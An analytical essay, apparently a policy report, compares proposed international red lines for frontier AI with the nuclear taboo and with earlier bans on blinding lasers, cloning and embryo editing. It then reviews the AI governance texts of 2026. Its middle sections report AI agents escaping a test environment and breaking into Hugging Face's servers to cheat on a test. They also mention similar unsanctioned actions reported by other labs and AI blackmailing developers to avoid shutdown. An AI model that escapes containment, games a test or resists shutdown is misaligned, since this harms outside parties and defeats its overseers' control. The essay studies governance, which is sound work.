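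The United States also faced one decision that closely resembled today's debate. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the government not to rush into developing the hydrogen bomb, which nobody had yet built. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought a test that broke the pledge would be detectable, and that America's existing atomic bombs would be enough to respond with. Truman ordered the work to proceed in January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test. The United States tested a full thermonuclear device in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in 1955.

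Fermi and Rabi proposed a pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb, under better conditions than AI campaigners have. Only two governments could have built the bomb soon, and a test would have been hard to hide. But Truman would not risk letting the Soviet Union build it first. His decision shows that a leader who already abhorred nuclear weapons could still choose to build a worse one. One failure does not prove that such bans are impossible, and the two governments never tried to negotiate a ban on the hydrogen bomb.

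Possession and use are also harder to separate for AI. A warhead in a bunker does nothing until someone orders its use, and in the 1960s American officials added electronic locks to prevent unauthorised launches. A company can similarly possess a model that can give dangerous information about viruses without allowing the forbidden use, by keeping it on its own servers and restricting who may ask it about them. This deals reasonably well with misuse by customers. It doesn't deal with a system that might act against its developers, because even running the system for testing or research is a form of use, and the system could act against them then.

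Norms about having a weapon and norms about using it can still support each other. Tannenwald argues, in the volume she and Acton contributed to, that no government can maintain a ban on possession for long by force or by denying others the materials. She says the members have to believe that the object is abhorrent, and the ban has to apply equally to all of them. Miotti's treaty would meet the second condition. The first is a problem because the forbidden system would be a more capable version of something that people like and use every day, whereas the hydrogen bomb had no everyday counterpart.

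### Shame without a guilty party

A person who orders a nuclear strike can expect to feel shame, or at least to face others' disapproval, whereas an AI system that copies itself or breaks into a hospital's computers has no reputation to protect. Developers train AI systems to refuse such acts, but this training is an engineering safeguard and can fail like any other.

The nuclear taboo has a similar weakness. Tannenwald expected it to mean little to terrorists, who might even enjoy the shock of breaking it, so she recommended tight control over bomb material. When violators feel no shame, governments have to keep the means out of their reach or put pressure on someone earlier in the supply chain who does care what others think.

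For AI that means the people who build, test and release the systems. But blame is harder to assign for AI than for nuclear weapons. Only the president can order an American nuclear launch, whereas thousands of people may have worked on a model, and none may have wanted what it did. People also judge accidents more gently than deliberate acts. Tannenwald thought the nuclear taboo could survive an accidental explosion because others could treat it as an aberration and take new precautions. If most breaches of AI red lines are accidents, companies could describe each one as an aberration.

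The stigma would have to attach to an earlier, deliberate act, as it does with drink-driving. Few drunk drivers intend to hurt anyone, and most get home safely, yet many people now think it shameful to drive drunk. Campaigners would need the public to condemn a company for training a system it had no good way to contain, even when nothing went wrong. This is possible, but it makes the rule more complicated than "none". Friends can see that a driver has had six beers, but only specialists can judge whether a laboratory's containment is good enough.

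### Bans that came before a disaster

Governments have sometimes agreed on a prohibition before a catastrophe occurred. The best example is probably the ban on blinding laser weapons, which they adopted in Vienna in October 1995 as a protocol to an existing treaty on conventional weapons. Several militaries had been working on lasers that could permanently blind soldiers, and a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale, but no army had used such weapons on a large scale.

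Several things made agreement easier. The Red Cross and other campaigners could describe the injury in a word, and everyone could imagine it. Blinding enemies gave armies little advantage over shooting them. The drafters also kept the ban narrow, covering lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blind people by accident. The United States, which had its own programmes, dropped its opposition that year.

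The protocol forbids governments to use such weapons or transfer them to anyone else, but, like the nuclear taboo, it does not forbid developing or keeping them. So even this unusually successful preventive ban is a much better precedent for a rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons than for a rule against building superintelligence.

Human cloning shows that governments can fail to ban something even when nearly all of them oppose it. In 2001, four years after scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, France and Germany proposed a binding treaty against cloning babies. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to also ban cloning embryos for medical research, while countries such as Britain and Belgium wanted to protect that research. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed 84 to 34 with 37 abstentions.

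AI campaigners could repeat this mistake. Governments might quickly agree that no AI system should launch a nuclear weapon, then lose that agreement by insisting that the same text also settle mass surveillance or the pace of research. The Global Call's long and varied list of examples makes that more likely, though its organisers never asked governments to adopt the whole list at once.

Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby in the two decades since the declaration. Many countries passed laws of their own, and scientists who tried would have ruined their careers. But the stigma was easy to maintain because cloning was very difficult, with Dolly the only live birth from 277 reconstructed eggs, and it offered neither a military advantage nor much of a market.

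Gene editing was a harder test, because by 2015 the tools were cheap and many laboratories had them. That December, an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus". The 2025 statement on superintelligence sets the same two conditions in very similar words.

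Less than three years later, in November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Some foreign scientists had known of his plans and had not raised a public alarm. He Jiankui and his colleagues had also written ethical principles, which a journal published and later retracted. The norm on embryo editing was conditional and had no inspector, and it failed to stop one ambitious scientist with a modest laboratory.

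More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui's work almost immediately, a court in Shenzhen sent him to prison for three years, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. A third edited child came from the same project, but no other researcher is known to have followed his example. The norm was stronger after its first breach, as Tannenwald thought the nuclear taboo might be if other countries treated a violator as an outcast.

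He Jiankui was easy to ostracize. He worked outside the mainstream of his field, he had exposed healthy children to unnecessary risk, and no government believed it would fall behind by punishing him. The leading AI companies, by contrast, are central to their field, and their governments count on them to beat foreign competitors. Scientists also had time to react to the embryo case because the edit could not spread quickly from three children to the rest of the world.

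## What governments have agreed, and how they reacted to breaches

Governments had banned some uses of AI before campaigners began asking for international red lines, and a few of these bans are binding law with heavy fines. Events in 2026 also showed how governments react when AI systems do something almost nobody wants.

### Prohibitions that already exist

In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It says AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". It makes no exception for emergencies, so on paper it is as strict as the nuclear taboo in that respect. But the recommendation is not binding, and governments can argue about how many people the police may watch before surveillance counts as "mass". China, whose police run some of the largest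 camera networks in the world, was a member at the time. The United States was not a member then, but it rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

The promise closest to the nuclear taboo came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They provided no way to check this, and the promise covers only the decision itself. AI could still analyse radar data, warn of an attack and recommend a launch, leaving a president a few minutes to agree. UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave a broader warning. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council on 24 November that integrating AI with nuclear command, control and communication systems was a recipe for catastrophe.

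The most detailed bans are in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. The article forbids, among other things, building a face-recognition database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet, and using biometric data to infer a person's political opinions. Employers may not use AI to read their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

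Even so, many of the EU's bans allow exceptions or depend on judgements of degree. The EU generally bars police from using live facial recognition in public places, but lets them use it to find a kidnapped child or prevent a terrorist attack. The ban on manipulative AI applies only if it causes, or is likely to cause, "significant harm". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* classifies about 90 per cent of the EU prohibitions it covers as conditional.

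On 2 December 2026 a further EU ban took effect, covering AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later. Legislators evidently found it easier to ban something that disgusts people than to require routine checks on systems that might treat them unfairly.

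The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, only requires each party to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. It does not list any banned practices.

### Bans on uses, fears about capabilities

The twenty-jurisdiction study, published in August 2026, is the best evidence of what governments outside the United States and China have forbidden. The researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of places that host no frontier developer, from Kenya and Brazil to Japan and the EU. They found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI. Of these, 90 restrict a use, 24 restrict a capability, and 13 forbid a harmful result however it comes about. About half of the use bans are binding, compared with only a fifth of the capability bans, or roughly five rules across all twenty jurisdictions.

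Few of the prohibitions address the dangers that most worry the drafters of red lines. Of the 127 prohibitions the researchers found, one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. The researchers excluded military and national security rules, so governments may have forbidden more than they counted. None of the 127 defines a level of capability at which it takes effect, even though the international debate is largely about capabilities.

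There are good reasons for this mismatch. A government whose citizens use models built abroad cannot license the builder, but it can punish a local employer or fraudster. Legislators could also add a ban on abusive images to existing criminal and online safety law, whereas they had no existing law on software that copies itself. However, officials can usually enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it.

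Governments that have tried to limit loss of control over AI have each done it differently, so diplomats seeking a common rule would have to choose one approach or write a new one. Ethics principles in the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. The Australian state of New South Wales has an assessment framework that limits self-replication and includes a real-time kill switch. Indian guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice obliges a company not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

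The strictest bans are the least likely to include a way to detect a breach. Of 39 absolute prohibitions, 27 have no means of detection, compared with 56 per cent of all 127 prohibitions. Most of the rest either rely on the regulated party to monitor itself or do not identify a monitor. By these figures, only about eight prohibitions assign monitoring to an outsider.

Governments might not hear about a breach. Half of the jurisdictions have no rule of their own requiring serious AI incidents to be reported, and outside the EU no developer in the study has a binding duty to report one. None of the rules requires anyone to report near misses. This matters because the most important AI incidents of 2026 happened during testing, before the developers released the models.

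### The break-ins of July 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a controlled test environment, where they were supposed to have no internet access. They had then hacked into Hugging Face, which runs a popular platform for sharing AI software. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the models did this to cheat on the test.

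OpenAI later published a technical report. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that run Hugging Face's service, and took full control of at least one. They obtained login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool.

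In the weeks after the OpenAI incident, Anthropic and Meta both reported that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed in July that agents it was testing had taken unsanctioned actions against real systems and people. It had recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. Because several organisations had the same trouble within a short time, carelessness at one laboratory is a poor explanation.

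### Whether the agents crossed a red line

Under the Beijing statement, no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. This seems to apply directly to the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in was plainly a cyberattack, and it was autonomous in the ordinary sense, because people had set the agents a test but had not asked them to attack another company.

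The word "serious" is hard to apply here. The agents copied private code and exposed credentials, which is more than a nuisance but far less harmful than the disasters that worried the Beijing scientists. If the line depends on the harm done, one could reasonably argue that the agents did not cross it.

But the scientists wrote that no system should "be able to" carry out such attacks. Agents that can take full control of a company's server could probably destroy what is on it, so they very likely had the forbidden ability. On this reading, OpenAI crossed the line when its models acquired that ability, perhaps weeks or months before the break-in revealed it. A model that performed the same attack on a dummy company in a sealed laboratory would also have crossed the line.

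The vaguest Beijing red line, which forbids AI systems to "unduly increase their power and influence", fits the incident better. "Unduly" is hard to apply in borderline cases, but agents that seize someone else's servers and passwords to cheat on a test have unduly increased their power by almost any standard.

The Global Call's example on hacking concerns the uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. OpenAI had not released these models, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in the way a power grid or a hospital is. So OpenAI probably crossed at least one of the Beijing lines but not the Global Call's later version.

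Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, offered a simpler test in a speech to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September. He said that "AI that escapes its testing environment", or that blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful". New Vision's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026) describes this as an apparent reference to the OpenAI incident.

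Under Türk's test, an agent is either inside its test environment or outside it, with no question of degree. Schelling's players might agree on a boundary of this kind. The test works well as a rule that laboratories must not let agents out. It is a less reliable measure of how powerful an agent is, because escape also depends on how secure the environment is. A modest model could get out of a badly built environment, and a very dangerous one might stay inside a good one until someone released it.

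### How officials responded

Besides better containment, Türk asked for "cast-iron guarantees" about the safety of AI, independent verification, and an agreement on red lines among the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains. He complained that everyone accepted the need to govern AI but little was happening. He promised to write to the companies himself, though his office can only embarrass them and has no power to fine them.

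American officials had some stronger tools. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that fifteen state attorneys general demanded that evidence about the OpenAI incident be preserved. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, among other things.

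The European Commission may go further. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August it has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover ($1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion) or €15 million, whichever is higher. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers tests on unreleased models. If they are right, the EU's strongest penalties would not apply to these break-ins, which happened during such tests.

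Ordinary hacking laws do not easily fill the gap, because they generally require intent to break in, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face.

The response was weak by the fourth mark of a categorical prohibition, which is revulsion or punishment after a breach. Officials were alarmed and began gathering evidence, but by early December they had not announced a penalty for the break-ins. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Most political discussion was about the conditions under which companies should continue, such as who should test their models and which incidents they should report.

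People reacted more strongly to a more familiar misuse of AI than to the July break-ins. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot Grok after users had made large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children with it. Anyone could understand what had happened to the victims, whereas readers needed some technical knowledge to see why break-ins to a company's servers were frightening.

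In fairness to the officials, the July break-ins were accidents that did limited damage, and the companies disclosed them. Governments may depend on a company's honesty to learn what its agents did, and if every disclosure led to a ban, the next company might keep quiet. For a similar reason, aviation authorities have long given pilots some protection from punishment when they report their own mistakes. Such a system is good at preventing accidents, but it makes a breach seem like something to learn from rather than something shameful.

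The closest nuclear parallel to the July incidents is probably the 1954 hydrogen bomb test that set off the mass antinuclear movement. It was partly an accident too, since the explosion was more than twice as large as the bomb's designers had predicted, and its fallout contaminated the crew of a distant Japanese fishing boat. The nuclear powers still took nine years to agree on a partial test ban. The July incidents may therefore still have a lasting effect, even if the official response was slow in the first few months.

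### A year of declarations

Governments issued many statements about AI in 2026, and the ones with the widest support tended to commit them to the least. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February that relied on voluntary cooperation and set no prohibitions or thresholds.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July, is open to every member state. The General Assembly held an opening session in September 2025, when Guterres also announced a 40-member scientific panel to provide independent evidence. Klare explains that the session was meant to let delegates express their views. The session also excluded military uses of AI, which kept autonomous weapons and nuclear command, where governments are closest to a clear prohibition, out of the discussion.

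The July break-ins visibly influenced the next statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published on 21 September. Leaders or ministers of twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, signed it that day, along with the president of the European Commission. The text, on the website of the President of Finland, refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems".

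The signatories asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The signatories did not propose any thresholds, and convening states was the only consequence they mentioned for crossing one.

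If governments had to meet within days of a dangerous advance, they might prevent a panic or agree on a temporary halt. But the American response to a nuclear strike would not depend on a meeting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, also noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing a day later.

The United States preferred to deal with companies directly. On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later. The commitments concern procedures, and the accord is not international, but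 it has earlier deadlines than most of the international texts. It also includes Google and Meta, which did not join the next agreement.

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris Call on 9 November. At the UN General Assembly in September, he had wanted countries to be able to audit the models they use, but had also said that France would take part in the race to build them, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The Paris text reflects both aims. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies and nine governments as signatories, with the governments now including Britain, France and Japan. The companies include OpenAI and Hugging Face, which signed less than four months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers.

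The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results, and share warnings about serious incidents. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves much to their discretion. The parties committed only to exploring whether a new mechanism for sharing information about incidents would help.

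One promise comes close to a red line. Developers committed to having ways to shut down "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. A company that kept this promise strictly would never run a model on its own machines without a way to switch it off. But the words "within their control" exclude models that anyone can download, as well as any copy that has escaped to someone else's computer, which is when people would most need a way to shut it down.

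Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French Center for AI Safety, one of the three organisers of the Global Call, thought the Paris text was too weak. The text sets no shared limits on risk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but neither the United States nor China signed.

Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged UN members to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to be open about near misses, which the existing reporting rules neglect. The next day he asked the Security Council for "common baselines" for frontier AI systems. He left member states to decide whether a baseline should become a threshold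 or even a prohibition.

The Barbados summit also showed that many poorer countries want AI diplomacy to expand their access to AI. Its closing appeal urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. In the 1960s, non-aligned countries could condemn nuclear weapons without giving up anything they had. Poorer countries today want AI, so a General Assembly majority for red lines may depend on a bargain like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered help with peaceful nuclear energy to countries that renounced the bomb.

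Britain made the last proposal of the autumn on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The principle is worded to allow no exceptions, but it would not forbid anything until governments decided what counts as control. The proposal's main attraction is that the United States and China are both in the G20.

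| Text or meeting | Backers | Does it forbid anything? | Does it set a threshold? | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi declaration, February | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | No | No | Voluntary cooperation |
| Geneva dialogue, July | Open to all UN members | No | No | Discussion |
| Call for Control, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | No | No, but it refers to future thresholds | Testing, incident reports, perhaps an institution |
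| White House accord, 29 September | The US government and AI companies | Nothing binding | No | Safety teams, auditors, internal controls |
| Paris Call, 9 November | 9 governments and 9 companies | No, though the shutdown promise comes close | No | Common evaluation, warnings, whistleblower channels |
| Guterres's request, 23 November | The UN Secretary-General | No | No | A framework within a year |
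| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November | Britain | Perhaps, depending on the meaning of "control" | Not yet | Oversight, disclosure, independent checks |

An agreement between Washington and Beijing could matter more than any of these, because the two countries build most of the frontier models. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) was discouraging, but officials from the two governments also held talks on AI guardrails that year. The 2024 promise about nuclear weapons came from a meeting between presidents, and a summit between Trump and Xi is the most likely place for another like it. So far, the talks have also not produced an announced limit that each government can hold the other to.

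A government can comply fully with most of the AI texts of 2026 while its companies build any system they like, provided that somebody tests it and reports what went wrong. By contrast, the non-binding UN resolutions that helped the nuclear taboo condemned a specific act. Testing and reporting may still be the right place to start, because governments cannot verify a red line without agreed tests, trained inspectors and a way to share findings, and several of the 2026 texts would help provide these.

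### The end-of-2026 deadline

The Global Call's target was to have working red lines by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, no international agreement lists red lines for frontier AI, and no inspectorate exists to enforce them.

Governments have come closer to one of the organisers' less demanding goals, a statement by willing governments that could launch negotiations. In the Call for Control, a sizeable group of governments asked UN members to consider a new institution. But they did not ask anyone to negotiate prohibitions, and their text does not use the phrase "red lines".

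*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* cites a February 2026 expert workshop that concluded an agreement would need agreed thresholds, means of verification, and a coalition of governments. Progress on these has also been uneven. The coalition has grown most. For verification, METR and similar groups now test frontier models before release, but they need the companies' permission and often get only days to work. Governments have not agreed on any thresholds, and the companies' own thresholds still differ.

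The fifteen-month deadline was probably never realistic. Lethal autonomous weapons are a narrower subject, and diplomats had been discussing them for nearly a decade when Guterres asked in 2023 for a treaty by 2026. In November 2026 he was still asking governments to begin negotiating it. The missed deadline is therefore weak evidence that governments will never accept red lines, though it is better evidence that even a year of alarming incidents did not persuade the most powerful governments to start drafting them.

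Guterres has now requested a framework to manage risks, rather than a list of things that AI must never do, and the next deadline is about November 2027. He will leave office before then, after a decade (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*), so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework.
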